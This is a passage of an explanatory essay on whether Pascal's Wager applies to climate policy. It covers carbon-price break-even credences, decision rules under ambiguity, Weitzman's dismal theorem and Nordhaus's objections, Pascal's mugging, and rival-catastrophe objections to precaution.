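The 41% is the benefit of living in a world without severe climate damage, which no policy can bring about. The choice depends on the difference within each row. Pricing carbon gains 17% if emissions cause warming and loses 7% if they do not. Each figure is a one-off sum, the present value of all future gains or losses, so the 7% is not a yearly loss. The gain is worth about two months of the world's current output, and the loss a little under four weeks.

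Let *q* be a person's credence that emissions do not cause warming. Pricing carbon has the higher expected utility when 17 × (1 − *q*) is greater than 7 × *q*, which is to say when

*q* < 17 / (17 + 7) ≈ 71%.

Van der Ploeg and Rezai round this to 70%. Oreskes's formula gives the equivalent threshold for credence in the mainstream view. If the policy costs 7 whichever view is right, it must prevent 24 in damage to leave a net gain of 17, so that credence must exceed 7/24, or about 29%.

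A 10% chance that the sceptics are right is far too small to justify waiting. With that chance included, pricing carbon has an expected gain of (0.9 × 17) − (0.1 × 7) = 14.6% of GDP, compared with 17% for someone who has no doubts. Waiting would be justified only if a needless carbon price cost more than nine times 17% of GDP, or about a year and a half of the world's output. If the sceptics' chance were 5%, it would have to cost more than three years' output. Only the kind of economic ruin that some opponents of climate policy predict would cost that much.

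### Choosing how high the price should be

Pascal's reader has to bet or not bet, whereas a government can set a carbon price at any level. Van der Ploeg and Rezai calculated the best price for 2020, and the warming that would follow if emissions do cause it, at different credences in the sceptics:

| Credence that emissions do not cause warming | Best price per ton of CO₂ | Peak warming if they do |
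|---|---|---|
| 0% | $21.1 | 3.3°C |
| 10% | $19.1 | 3.5°C |
| 30% | $15.0 | 3.8°C |
| 50% | $10.8 | 4.2°C |
| 70% | $6.6 | 4.8°C |
| 90% | $2.2 | 6.3°C |
| 100% | $0 | 7.0°C |

The carbon price falls almost in proportion to the chance that the sceptics are right, because a 10% chance that a ton of carbon dioxide does no harm lowers the expected harm from emitting it by 10%.

The break-even point of 71% also matters less when we can choose any carbon price. At a credence of 80% in the sceptics' view, no carbon price is the better option in the two-column table, but only because the alternative is the full price that suits someone with no doubts. The best price at 80% is $4.4, so a person who thinks the sceptics are probably right still has reason to support a low carbon price, if collecting it costs little.

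In all three versions of van der Ploeg and Rezai's work, a 10% credence in the sceptics lowers the initial carbon price by less than a tenth, though the prices themselves differ. In the 2017 VoxEU summary, the price falls from $14.7 to $13.3 per ton. In the longer paper, the 2020 price falls from $21.1 to $19.1, which the journal version, *The agnostic's response to climate deniers* (2019), rounds to $21 and $19. If policymakers discount the future less, the same credence lowers the price from $91 to $84.

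Discounting, which means giving future gains and losses less weight than present ones, has a much bigger effect. The standard version discounts at about 4.4% a year, so $100 of damage a century from now counts for about $1.35 today. The alternative, which follows the Stern Review's view that it is wrong to care less about later generations, uses about 2.1% for the government's decisions. The same damage then counts for about $12.50, and the best carbon price more than quadruples. Two people who agree about the science but discount at different rates can therefore disagree far more about the carbon price than a believer and a mild doubter who use the same rate.

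To illustrate realistic credences, van der Ploeg and Rezai use a 2009 survey in which 97% of climate specialists and 58% of the American public said that human activity contributes significantly to warming. They treat the remaining 3% and 42% as credences in the sceptics' view, which give prices of $20.5 and $12.5. This step is shaky because the share of people who hold a view is not the probability that it is true. Only the evidence can show how low the sceptics' probability should be.

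### Maximin, regret and ambiguity

For policymakers who think nobody can put a probability on a whole branch of science being wrong, van der Ploeg and Rezai suggest maximin, which means choosing the policy with the best worst-case outcome. The worst outcome is 17% with a carbon price and 0% without one, so maximin favours the price.

Both of these worst outcomes are in the row where emissions cause warming, so the sceptic's row doesn't affect the choice. If any price can be chosen, maximin leads to the full $21.1, the same price that someone certain of the mainstream view would choose. This is an odd way of taking the sceptics seriously, because someone following maximin would charge the full price even if the evidence had turned overwhelmingly against human-caused warming, as long as such warming remained possible.

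**Minimax regret**, the rule that Simberg recommended, also favours the carbon price, because the maximum regret is 7% with the price and 17% without it. With two acts and two states, minimax regret always agrees with expected utility at a credence of one half in each state. The price is therefore the better choice even if the sceptics have a one-half chance of being right, which is a very generous assumption.

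The sceptics have some influence on the regret rule when there are more policies to choose from. In Rezai and van der Ploeg's *Climate Economics for the Age of President Trump* (2017), a set of slides for a symposium in Paris, the rule has to choose between policies designed for different climate models. Three of the models are standard ones, DICE, PAGE and FUND. The slides call the fourth TRUMP, for "Temperature Response Unimportant for Macroeconomic Performance". With only the standard models in the comparison, the FUND policy has the smallest maximum regret, and its carbon price starts at $51 per ton of carbon. Adding the sceptical model shifts the choice to the PAGE policy, which starts at $47. (A ton of carbon makes about 3.7 tons of carbon dioxide, so these figures are not comparable with the earlier ones.)

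**Ambiguity aversion** is a dislike of not knowing which model or probability is correct, in addition to any ordinary dislike of risk. It works like a dial between expected utility and maximin. Let *W*₁ be total welfare if emissions cause warming, *W*₂ total welfare if they do not, and *A* the strength of the aversion. An ambiguity-averse person chooses as if their credence in the sceptics were not *q* but *q\**, where

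*q\** / (1 − *q\**) = [*q* / (1 − *q*)] × (*W*₁ / *W*₂)^*A*.

If *A* is zero, nothing changes. The world is worse off if emissions cause warming, so *W*₁ is smaller than *W*₂. Any *A* above zero therefore lowers the credence in the sceptics and raises the carbon price. As *A* grows without limit, *q\** falls to zero and the result is the maximin policy.

Ambiguity aversion of ordinary strength adds little to what expected utility already recommends. Van der Ploeg and Rezai give an example in which an *A* of 800 turns a 50% credence in the sceptics into an effective 20%, which would strengthen the case for a high carbon price. But the slides give 60 as a typical estimate of *A*, and at that value the credence falls only to about 48%. The two values of total welfare are both around 105 years' worth of current output and differ by less than 0.2%, so their ratio has little effect unless the exponent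 is very large.

### Changing the numbers

The break-even point is only as good as the 17% and the 7%. Van der Ploeg and Rezai recalculated both under other assumptions, and the formula then gives a new break-even point for each:

| Assumption | Gain if emissions cause warming | Loss if they do not | Break-even credence in the sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 17% | 7% | 71% |
| Damage rises faster at high temperatures | 189% | 12% | 94% |
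| Slower economic growth | 11% | 5% | 69% |
| Less discounting by governments | 968% | 160% | 86% |

The 94% figure deserves little weight because it assumes that the world loses half its output at 6°C of warming, and the paper states that no empirical studies have measured the costs at such temperatures. The case of slower growth is more informative. Slower growth reduces the gain by a third, but it also lowers the cost of the best policy, so the break-even point hardly changes.

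A harder test reduces the gain and leaves the loss at 7%. The break-even credence is then 50% for a gain of 7%, 30% for a gain of 3%, and 12.5% for a gain of 1%. Someone with a 10% credence in the sceptics should support the carbon price unless the gain is below about 0.8% of GDP, which is less than a twentieth of the original estimate.

The result is less secure against higher costs, because they increase the loss in one row and reduce the gain in the other. Suppose the policy still avoids 24% of damage but costs 14% instead of 7%. The net gain falls to 10%, and the break-even credence to 10/24, or 42%. If the cost reaches 24%, the gain disappears, and the policy is a mistake even for someone who accepts all of the climate science. A uniform worldwide carbon price is about the cheapest way to cut emissions, and real policies are usually patchier and more expensive. A sceptic who says that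 mitigation costs more than it saves therefore has a stronger argument here than one who says that there is a small chance the scientists are wrong.

### What has changed since 2017

The 7°C of warming without a carbon price now looks the most outdated of the inputs. The United Nations Environment Programme's annual *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) projected 2.8°C this century under current policies, down from 3.1°C in the previous edition. Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026) reported that the figure was still 2.8°C in October 2026, or 2.6°C if countries fully deliver their latest pledges.

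The 7°C projection is an eventual peak with no carbon price anywhere, while UNEP's figure is for this century and includes governments' existing policies. A government deciding today starts from those policies and has less warming left to prevent. In the 2013 model, the best carbon price lowered the peak by more than 3.5°C. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that even the lowest path UNEP now considers possible would peak at 1.7–1.8°C, about one degree below the current course. These central projections leave out the chance of much more extreme warming.

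The economic model has changed too, mostly in the opposite direction. *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus 2024) presents the 2023 edition of DICE, which projects warming of 3.6°C in 2100 under current policies and 2.6°C under the policy that best balances costs and benefits. It estimates that 3°C of warming would reduce output by 3.1%, and its estimate of damage at a given temperature is almost twice that of the 2016 edition. Under the best policy, an extra ton of carbon dioxide emitted in 2025 does $59 of damage. A 10% chance that it does none would lower the expected damage to about $53.

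Barrage and Nordhaus estimate that the best policy would gain the world $120 trillion compared with current policies. That is slightly less than a year's output, up from two months' output in the 2013 model. None of their scenarios assumes that emissions are harmless, so there is no new figure for the loss in that case. But the loss would have to be about 40% of a year's output to bring the break-even point back down to 71%.

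This gain may well be too high if UNEP's projection of 2.8°C is closer to the truth than 3.6°C. Damage in the 2023 model rises with the square of the warming, so reducing warming from 3.6°C to 2.6°C avoids nearly six times as much damage in 2100 as reducing it from 2.8°C to 2.6°C. As a rough check, we can divide the original 17% gain by six and leave the loss at 7%, although a smaller cut in emissions would also cost less. The break-even credence is then about 29%. The margin is much narrower than in 2017, but a sceptic who claims only a 5% or 10% chance of being right still has no case for waiting.

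### Why the argument is not Pascalian

Van der Ploeg and Rezai say they base their approach on Pascal's Wager, and they present the 70% threshold as the result "if one follows Pascal". In a footnote, they concede the main difference, that the stakes in the climate are finite. The threshold therefore cannot come from Pascal's argument, in which the exact credence makes no difference. With the 17% and 7% figures, someone who is 80% confident that emissions are harmless should reject the full carbon price, while someone who is 10% confident should accept it.

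The continuous version is more like Pascal's Wager in that any credence above zero in the mainstream view justifies some carbon price, but the amount depends on the credence. On these figures, someone who gives the mainstream view one chance in a thousand should pay about two cents a ton, whereas Pascal would have them stake everything.

Maximin and minimax regret do without probabilities, but they are not Pascalian either, because neither relies on enormous stakes.

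## Infinite stakes and very large stakes

Pascal's prize is infinite, while the damage from climate change would be finite, however severe. The article in *First Things* treats this as a weakness in the climate argument. But the infinite prize also causes a problem for the Wager, one that the climate argument doesn't have.

### Every act has the same infinite value

Suppose someone tosses a coin, planning to live devoutly if it lands heads and to forget the matter if it lands tails. By Pascal's arithmetic, this plan is as good as wagering for God outright, because half of infinity is still infinity. A plan to become devout only after rolling a six or winning next week's lottery also has infinite expected utility. Hájek calls such plans mixed strategies and credits the point to Richard Jeffrey and Antony Duff, who raised it in the 1980s.

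Even without the coin, someone who ignores Pascal and goes out for a beer has some chance of ending up religious, and that chance multiplied by infinity is infinite. Hájek says the same of a person who practises devil worship in order to wager against God. Every act that might end in the prize has the same infinite expectation, so the rule of choosing the act with the highest expected utility can't rank one above another. A person could accept all three of Pascal's premises and still have no reason to wager for God rather than go out for a beer.

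One remedy, which George Schlesinger proposed in 1994, is to break the tie by choosing the act most likely to win the prize. Hájek finds this plausible, but it is an extra principle that Pascal never uses. Another remedy is to adopt a number system in which half of an infinite number is smaller than the whole. In those systems infinity plus one is also larger than infinity, so something could be better than salvation, which Pascal took to be the best thing possible.

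Bartha (2007), in *Taking Stock of Infinite Value*, tries to avoid both difficulties by comparing outcomes with one another instead of assigning each its own utility. Salvation can then be infinitely better than any worldly good, while a 50% chance of salvation is worth half as much as certain salvation. If his method works, the Wager is valid again, though a doubter can still reject its premises.

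The argument needs no repair when the stakes are finite, because probabilities then affect the expected value of each act. On van der Ploeg and Rezai's figures, a person who gives the sceptics a 10% chance of being right expects a carbon price to bring a gain of 14.6% of GDP, and expects half that gain from tossing a coin to decide whether to have one.

Counting human extinction as an infinite loss brings back the problem of infinite stakes. If cutting emissions would reduce the chance of extinction from 1% to 0.1%, the expected loss would be infinite either way, so the calculation would show no benefit from the cuts.

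### The dismal theorem

An expected loss can be infinite even when every possible loss is finite. This happens if the losses grow faster than their probabilities shrink, so that their weighted sum grows without limit. Martin Weitzman's dismal theorem gives conditions under which the expected loss from climate change would be infinite in this way.

The first ingredient is a fat tail, a distribution in which the probability of an outcome falls only slowly as the outcome becomes more extreme. Unlike people's heights, which have a thin tail, earthquake sizes have a fat one. Japan's March 2011 earthquake was six times larger than any previously measured there, and Chicago Policy Review's *Once In A Centillion Years* compares it to a woman 20 feet tall.

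Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, fits two curves to climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. They agree about the middle of the range:

| Climate sensitivity of at least | Probability with a fat tail | Probability with a thin tail |
|---|---|---|
| 3°C | 50% | 50% |
| 4.5°C | 15% | 15% |
| 6°C | 6% | 2% |
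| 10°C | 1.4% | 0.00007% |
| 12°C | 0.8% | 0.00000003% |

On the fat-tailed curve, doubling the temperature cuts the probability to about an eighth, however high the temperature already is. The probability falls faster and faster on the thin-tailed curve, and at 10°C it is 20,000 times smaller than on the fat-tailed one. Weitzman chose these curves as illustrations, and later assessments have narrowed the likely range.

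His original estimates were more alarming. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, treated 22 published studies as equally credible and inferred from them a 5% chance that climate sensitivity exceeds 7°C. He then allowed for the carbon that warming might release from thawing soils. Without feedbacks, doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by 1.2°C. With feedbacks of strength *g*, the warming is 1.2 / (1 − *g*). A sensitivity of 7°C corresponds to a *g* of about 0.83, and adding 0.067 for the released carbon raises the warming to about 11.5°C. This small addition has a large effect because *g* is already close to 1.

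Weitzman estimated a 5% chance that warming would eventually exceed 10°C and a 1% chance that it would exceed 20°C. He called these figures "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates", and his theorem does not depend on them.

The tail is fat because we don't know how widely the growth of consumption varies. Suppose growth over the next two centuries follows a bell curve, which has thin tails. If we knew how wide the curve was, we could treat a total collapse as practically impossible. But we have to estimate the width from a limited number of observations, and it might be larger than we think. Averaging over all the possible widths produces a curve that looks much like the original in the middle but has fat tails. More observations make the tails thinner, but no finite number makes them thin. We have observed few planetary catastrophes, so the data are poorest for the extreme outcomes that matter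 most to the theorem.

**Utility without a lower bound.** Let *c* be consumption per person after subtracting all climate damage, with today's level set at 1. Economists often assume that utility is *c*^(1 − *η*) / (1 − *η*), where *η* measures aversion to risk. With Weitzman's value of 2 for *η*, utility is −1/*c*. Halving consumption from today's level lowers utility from −1 to −2, and halving it again lowers utility to −4. Utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero.

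A simplified example shows why the sum diverges when these two assumptions are combined. Suppose the probability that consumption halves *n* times is proportional to 1/*n*².

| Halvings | Consumption left | Relative probability | Utility | Probability × utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1 | −2 | −2 |
| 2 | 25% | 1/4 | −4 | −1 |
| 7 | 0.8% | 1/49 | −128 | −2.6 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 1/100 | −1,024 | −10 |
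| 20 | 0.0001% | 1/400 | −1,048,576 | −2,621 |

The expected utility is the sum of the last column, including the rows left out here. The twentieth halving is a quarter as likely as the tenth but about a thousand times worse, so the rarest outcomes contribute the most and the sum has no limit. Weitzman's proof uses the expected value of an extra unit of consumption instead of expected utility, but that value diverges for the same reason.

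### Putting a floor under the loss

Weitzman didn't think anyone should pay an infinite amount to prevent climate change. In the 2009 paper he makes the answer finite by setting a floor on consumption, comparable to starvation, at which the loss stops growing. To choose the floor he uses the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from how much people will pay to reduce a small risk of dying. If survival is worth *V* times a year's consumption and *η* is 2, the floor is 1 / (1 + *V*) of today's consumption. This is about 1% if *V* is 100, which is roughly in line with studies of individual lives, and about 0.1% if *V* is 1,000, which is perhaps more suitable for the survival of civilisation.

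In the simplified example, suppose we set the floor at seven halvings, which is close to 1%, and give every worse outcome a utility of −128. The sum is then about −28. With the floor at ten halvings it is about −129, and at twenty it is about −57,000. These sums are all finite, but they justify very different amounts of spending, and we cannot determine by observation which floor is right.

In the 2011 article Weitzman illustrates the same difficulty with money. A statistical life in the United States was worth about $10 million, or 200 years of average income. On his fat-tailed curve, greenhouse gases at 800 parts per million would carry about a 1 in 20 chance of at least 10°C of warming. If that much warming meant the death of humanity, removing the risk would be worth about ten years' income to each person. On the thin-tailed curve the chance is 0.64%, and the same calculation gives a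 little over one year's income.

The contrast is even greater at 500 parts per million. The chance of 10°C is then 0.83% on one curve and about one in ten billion on the other, so avoiding it is worth either $83,000 a person or a tenth of a cent. Weitzman admits that his example has many serious flaws, including that the disaster would take centuries to arrive. He calls infinity "a side show" and says the real trouble is that the results depend so heavily on guesses about extremes. He concludes that fat tails favour larger cuts in emissions than standard models recommend, but cannot say how much larger. This conclusion is more modest than the case for unlimited spending that Bergkamp attacked.

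### Nordhaus's objections

William Nordhaus, who created the DICE model, replied to Weitzman in a series of papers. In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009), he accepts that the choice of distribution matters but argues that the theorem holds only under limited conditions.

Nordhaus's simplest objection concerns utility that falls without limit. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he imagines that we could deflect a killer asteroid for $10 trillion. If zero consumption is infinitely bad, we should pay this however unlikely the asteroid is to hit us, even if the chance is one in a number written as 1 followed by a million zeros. Nordhaus thinks near-zero consumption is extremely bad but not infinitely bad, and that societies tolerate tiny risks of ruin when prevention costs too much.

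This objection succeeds against the version without a floor, but Weitzman already includes one. If we value each of eight billion lives at $10 million, preventing a 1 in 100 billion chance of losing them all is worth $800,000, far less than $10 trillion. Including future generations would raise the figure, perhaps enormously, and we would again have to decide where the loss stops growing.

Nordhaus also shows that a fat tail is not enough. In the simplified example, if each further halving of consumption is a quarter as likely as the one before, the tail is still fat in his sense. But the loss of utility only doubles each time, so the expected loss is finite. It becomes infinite only if the tail is fat enough, or people are risk-averse enough, that losses grow at least as fast as their probabilities shrink.

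To measure how fat the tail is, he collected data on falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Output fell by more than half in 1.1% of cases, mostly because of wars and turmoil in commodity prices. From the rate at which larger falls became less likely, he calculated that the theorem would apply only if *η* were at least 4. He considers this more risk aversion than people normally show.

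These figures are useful evidence about national disasters, but a ruined country can import food and its people can leave, which would be impossible if the whole planet were ruined. Nordhaus himself says that climate shocks differ from other extreme shocks, and the largest falls in his data had a fatter tail than the rest.

Another way to stop the sum from diverging is to limit the warming. Nordhaus uses 400,000 years of ice-core data, in which temperature and carbon dioxide rise and fall together. Some of that link comes from temperature's effect on carbon dioxide, so attributing all of it to carbon dioxide's effect on temperature gives an estimate of climate sensitivity that is too high, at about 11°C. He suggests cutting off the distribution at around 12°C. He also objects to how Weitzman combined the 22 studies. Averaging the upper ends of partly independent studies exaggerates the uncertainty,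 much as averaging the error margins of a small poll and a huge one would ignore the huge poll's greater precision.

Weitzman answers that a limit on temperature does not limit the harm. In the version of DICE that he examined, 10°C of warming reduces output by only 19%. If the economy grows by 2% a year for two centuries, people would then be 44 times richer than today instead of 55 times. He finds this hard to believe and cites research on heat stress at 11–12°C of warming, when more than half of today's population would live in places where, at least once a year, about six hours of exposure would be fatal. Weitzman acknowledges that Nordhaus never intended his damage formula for such temperatures, but without a better formula, a model will make even extreme warming appear to do little economic harm.

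The theorem is also limited to how bad the future might be, whereas a government needs to know how much a particular measure would improve it. Nordhaus points out that if no policy could prevent the worst asteroid strikes, those strikes should not influence asteroid policy, however much they add to the expected loss. The same applies to any climate catastrophe that would happen with or without further emissions cuts.

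### Other catastrophes and time to learn

Climate change is one of several possible catastrophes. *The End of Doom and Cost-Benefit Methodology* reproduces Nordhaus's list, which includes nuclear proliferation, rogue weeds and bugs, tropical diseases, "enslavement by advanced robots" and strangelets, which are hypothetical particles that might destroy ordinary matter. If a small chance of an unlimited loss justifies unlimited spending, it does so for every item on the list. Nordhaus warned that we would "dissolve in a sea of anxiety".

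Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, calls this "rhetorical excess" and accuses Nordhaus of using guilt by association. Weitzman had drawn up his own list of about half a dozen serious rivals to climate change. He accepts that each may deserve a rough estimate of how likely it is and what to do about it, but other dangers are no reason to ignore climate change.

He is right if the losses are finite, because a government can then compare the risks and spend most where spending achieves most. But if every expected loss is infinite, the government can't use the calculation to decide whether to begin with the climate or the asteroids, so Nordhaus's objection to the unlimited version stands.

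Nordhaus also expects governments to notice an approaching disaster and change course. Weitzman replies that carbon dioxide stays in the air too long for this to be a safe plan. In the 2011 article, he cites calculations of what would happen if emissions stopped completely after carbon dioxide peaked at 800 parts per million. The concentration would still be around 650 after a century and 500 after a thousand years, compared with 280 before the Industrial Revolution.

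*The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (Nordhaus 2011) concludes that no universal rule determines when cost-benefit analysis applies. By then the two economists both wanted more research into extremes, and neither thought the theorem gave an amount to spend.

### Two advisers on fire insurance

A policymaker still has to decide which economist to believe. Weitzman compares this to choosing between two advisers on fire insurance. One says you don't need it because so few houses like yours burn down, and the other says you need complete cover. If they seem equally credible, you would not toss a coin, because being uninsured in a fire is so much worse than paying for cover you turn out not to need.

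Weitzman gives no figures. Suppose that the first adviser puts the yearly risk of fire at 1 in 10,000 and the second puts it at 1 in 1,000. You find the first more convincing, with a credence of 0.6 against 0.4. Your own probability of a fire is then

(0.6 × 0.0001) + (0.4 × 0.001) = 0.00046.

If the cover would be worth $500,000 to you after a fire, its expected value is 0.00046 × $500,000 = $230 a year. At a premium of $200, it is worth buying, even though you think the first adviser is probably right and the cover is worth only $50 on that adviser's figures.

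The second adviser has more influence on the result because wrongly ignoring their advice costs more than wrongly following it. But the credences still matter, since the insurance is worth $200 only if your credence in the second adviser is above one third. This is a good model for a doubter who thinks the alarming climate studies are probably wrong but might be right. It also fits Simberg's demand that insurance be reasonably priced.

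If the second adviser's theory instead implied an infinite expected loss, any credence in it above zero would decide the choice, and we would have a Pascalian argument again. The unlimited version of the dismal theorem implies such a loss. A person who gives it one chance in a million of being the right model has an infinite expected loss, because a millionth of infinity is infinite.

Fire insurance pays you after the fire, whereas cutting emissions is more like fireproofing the house, and may only partly work. If fireproofing removed half of the risk, it would be worth $115 in this example, so it would not be worth buying for $200.

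### Pascal's mugging

Finite stakes can still cause difficulties, because a large enough finite number can have much the same effect as infinity. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky described this problem in 2007 and called it "Pascal's mugging", and the philosopher Nick Bostrom turned it into a short dialogue in 2009. In Bostrom's version, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises him an enormous reward the next day.

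Suppose Pascal thinks there is one chance in a quadrillion that the mugger will keep his word. If the mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days of life, the expected value of the deal is 1,000 happy days, which is surely worth a wallet. Pascal may answer that bigger promises are less believable, but the mugger can always promise more, so this answer protects Pascal only if his credence shrinks at least as fast as the promises grow.

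Almost everyone agrees that Pascal should keep his wallet. There are several proposals for explaining why, and each has a cost.

One response is to **limit utility**, so that no outcome can be better or worse than some fixed amount. A small enough probability of even the worst outcome then can't outweigh a sure loss. Weitzman's floor on consumption is a limit of this kind. The drawback is that outcomes near the limit hardly differ in value. If losing ten billion lives is already 99% as bad as the worst possible loss, then losing a trillion more adds at most the remaining 1%, and we should do very little to prevent it.

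The economist Robin Hanson suggested that the probability we assign to a stranger's claim should fall in proportion to the number of people the stranger claims to be able to affect, since very few people could ever be in such a position. This deals well with Pascal's mugger, but it can make us too reluctant to accept good evidence for something extraordinary. A rule that discounted any claim to be able to kill millions would have been a poor guide to nuclear weapons. Hanson's argument also has less force when the claim comes from physical measurements, as it does with the climate, than when it comes from a mugger.

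One approach is to ignore tiny probabilities. In the eighteenth century, the French naturalist Georges-Louis Leclerc, Comte de Buffon, proposed treating any chance below 1 in 10,000 as zero. He chose that figure because it was about the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day, a risk such men do not worry about. The philosopher Bradley Monton defends a far lower threshold of about 1 in 2 quadrillion in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019).

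Any threshold makes a very small difference in probability matter too much. Under Buffon's rule, a homeowner with a fire risk of 1 in 9,999 should consider insurance, but a neighbour with a risk of 1 in 10,001 should refuse $500,000 of cover for a dollar. The rule also depends on how we divide up the possibilities. A 1% chance of extreme warming can be divided into 101 narrower temperature ranges, each with a chance just below 1 in 10,000, and someone who ignored them one at a time would ignore the whole danger. Defenders can avoid this second problem by applying the threshold to the total chance of an outcome at least as bad as a given one.

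Small risks also add up over time. A risk of 1 in 20,000 each year falls below Buffon's threshold, but over a century it comes to about 1 in 200. Someone who applied the rule to each year separately would never act, even though the risk over the century is well above the threshold.

These costs are hard to avoid altogether. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives a 0.999 probability of ten years. This looks like an excellent trade, and so does the next, which again multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, the ticket is for an unimaginably long life, but the chance of getting it is less than 1 in 10²¹.

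The dying person has three options. They can accept the final ticket, and with it the reasoning that would lead Pascal to hand over his wallet. They can refuse some trade along the way, turning down a vastly longer life to avoid a tiny increase in risk. Or they can say that each ticket is better than the one before but that the final ticket is not better than the first. All three options are uncomfortable, though refusing a trade seems the least bad for anyone who wants to keep the wallet.

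### Which climate risks are small enough to ignore

Most arguments for climate action involve probabilities far above any of these thresholds. Buffett's deliberately low figure for a major disaster was 1%, which is a hundred times Buffon's threshold. In van der Ploeg and Rezai's model, the carbon price was worth having only if a person gave the mainstream view a probability of more than about 29%. A sceptic can dispute these numbers, but they are too high for the arguments to be dismissed as cases of Pascal's mugging.

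Warming above 10°C is a harder case. Weitzman's fat-tailed curve gives a 1.4% chance that climate sensitivity is this high, and his thin-tailed curve gives less than one in a million. The second figure is small enough for Buffon to ignore, though not for Monton. But a person who is unsure which curve is right has to combine them, as with the two fire advisers. Someone with a 10% credence in the fat-tailed curve should put the probability at about 0.14%, or 1 in 700. To get below Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000, that credence would have to be under 0.7%. Confidence in the thin-tailed curve therefore makes the risk negligible only if it is very high, or if new evidence has also thinned the fat-tailed curve.

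Some possibilities may well fall below a reasonable threshold. Weitzman discusses a runaway release of methane from deposits under the seabed, which he gives a "very small and unknown" probability and a timescale of centuries. An argument resting entirely on this, or on warming that made the whole planet uninhabitable, would face the objections to Pascal's mugger. This leaves open how strong the evidence for a disaster must be before it justifies precautions.

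Climate policy does not have to rest on such cases. In *Climate change fat tails my paper with Gerard Roe*, the economist Yoram Bauman quotes the paper's conclusion that the most pressing questions are about the effects of 3–6°C of warming and how far economic growth could cushion them, not the likelihood of 10 or 20°C. Even Weitzman's thin-tailed curve gives a 15% chance that climate sensitivity is at least 4.5°C.

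## Rival catastrophes and the precautionary principle

In the calculations so far, cutting emissions may waste money but never causes a catastrophe. A sceptic can object that if a small chance of ruin is a reason to cut emissions, then a small chance that the cuts will ruin us looks like a reason not to. Critics of Pascal's Wager have long made an objection of the same form.

### A god who rewards doubters

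The eighteenth-century French philosopher Denis Diderot remarked that an imam could use Pascal's reasoning just as well. If a small chance of infinite happiness is a reason to live as a Catholic, it is equally a reason to live as a Muslim. This is the simplest form of the many-gods objection. It doesn't yet support unbelief, because an unbeliever would gain nothing from either god.

J. L. Mackie and several other philosophers therefore add a god who saves doubters and lets believers perish. Duncan, in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager*, sets out the result in a table like this one:

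| | A god who saves Christians | A god who saves Muslims | A god who saves doubters | No god |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Christianity** | ∞ | finite | finite | finite |
| **Islam** | finite | ∞ | finite | finite |
| **Unbelief** | finite | finite | ∞ | finite |

Every row now has infinite expected utility, provided each god has a probability above zero, so by Pascal's own arithmetic doubt is as good a bet as faith. The doubter only has to admit that the third god might exist, not believe in it.

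Duncan thinks this is too easy because it relies on the same arithmetic that made going out for a beer as good as wagering for God. He suggests treating salvation as an arbitrarily large finite good, so that probabilities matter again. Christianity is then a better bet than unbelief whenever the god who saves Christians is more probable than the god who saves doubters, even if their probabilities are only 2 in 100,000 and 1 in 100,000, respectively.

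This rescues Pascal's argument only if we can tell which god is more probable, and Duncan argues that we can't. Scripture gives some weak support to the god who saves Christians. But if the evidence for God is insufficient, rewarding people for respecting that fact would be a little less unjust than rewarding them for ignoring it. Duncan puts both probabilities well below 1% and doubts that anyone can weigh such different considerations precisely enough to say which is larger.

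### When the precaution is the danger

The philosopher Neil Manson brought the objection into environmental policy in 2002. Turner and Hartzell (2004) explain in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* that Manson found the same three parts in every version of the principle. The damage condition describes the harm to avoid, the knowledge condition specifies how much we must know about the link between an activity and that harm, and the remedy is the action to take, which can be anything from paying for research to a complete ban.

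Manson uses the name "catastrophe principle" for the version in which the harm is catastrophic and the knowledge condition is as weak as possible. Under this principle, we should apply the remedy if an activity could conceivably lead to catastrophe. But the remedy could conceivably lead to catastrophe too. In Manson's example, which Rendall (2017) repeats in *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk*, emission cuts cause a worldwide depression, and militarist regimes come to power and start a nuclear war. This is conceivable, so the catastrophe principle forbids the cuts as well as the emissions.

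Jon Elster (2003), in *Pascal and decision theory*, offers a similar example, in which a plausible model of the atmosphere predicts human extinction unless we drastically reduce our use of fossil fuels. The probability may be small, but no finite benefit from burning the fuel seems large enough to outweigh the risk. Elster then asks what we should do if a plausible model of society also predicts that using less fossil fuel will lead to economic collapse, nuclear war and a nuclear winter that kills everyone.

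These examples let a sceptic use the Wager against cutting emissions without disputing any climate science. The sceptic can accept that emissions are dangerous and still say that cutting them might be fatal. In *A Prudential Argument for Precaution under Uncertainty and High Risk*, Haller follows Pascal and the American philosopher William James in arguing that uncertain models of catastrophe can give us prudential reasons for precaution, even if the models don't convince us. But an uncertain model of economic collapse could apparently give us the same kind of reason to keep burning coal.

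The conflict also arises with more familiar dangers. *The Paralyzing Principle*, an article from the Cato Institute, points out that many people fear nuclear power because an accident could be catastrophic, but a country without it is likely to rely on fossil fuels. A principle that forbids any activity with a chance of catastrophe would forbid both nuclear power and fossil fuels.

With finite stakes, we can work out what the sceptic needs to show. Let *D* be the loss in either disaster and *C* the ordinary cost of cutting emissions. Let *a* be the amount by which the cuts lower the probability of a climate disaster, and *b* the amount by which they raise the probability of a disaster of their own. If nothing else is at stake, cutting emissions is better when

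(*a* − *b*) × *D* > *C*.

If *a* is 1% and *b* is 0.1%, the rival disaster takes away only a tenth of the benefit. If *b* is 1.1%, the cuts would be a mistake even if they were free, and a worse disaster would make them a bigger mistake.

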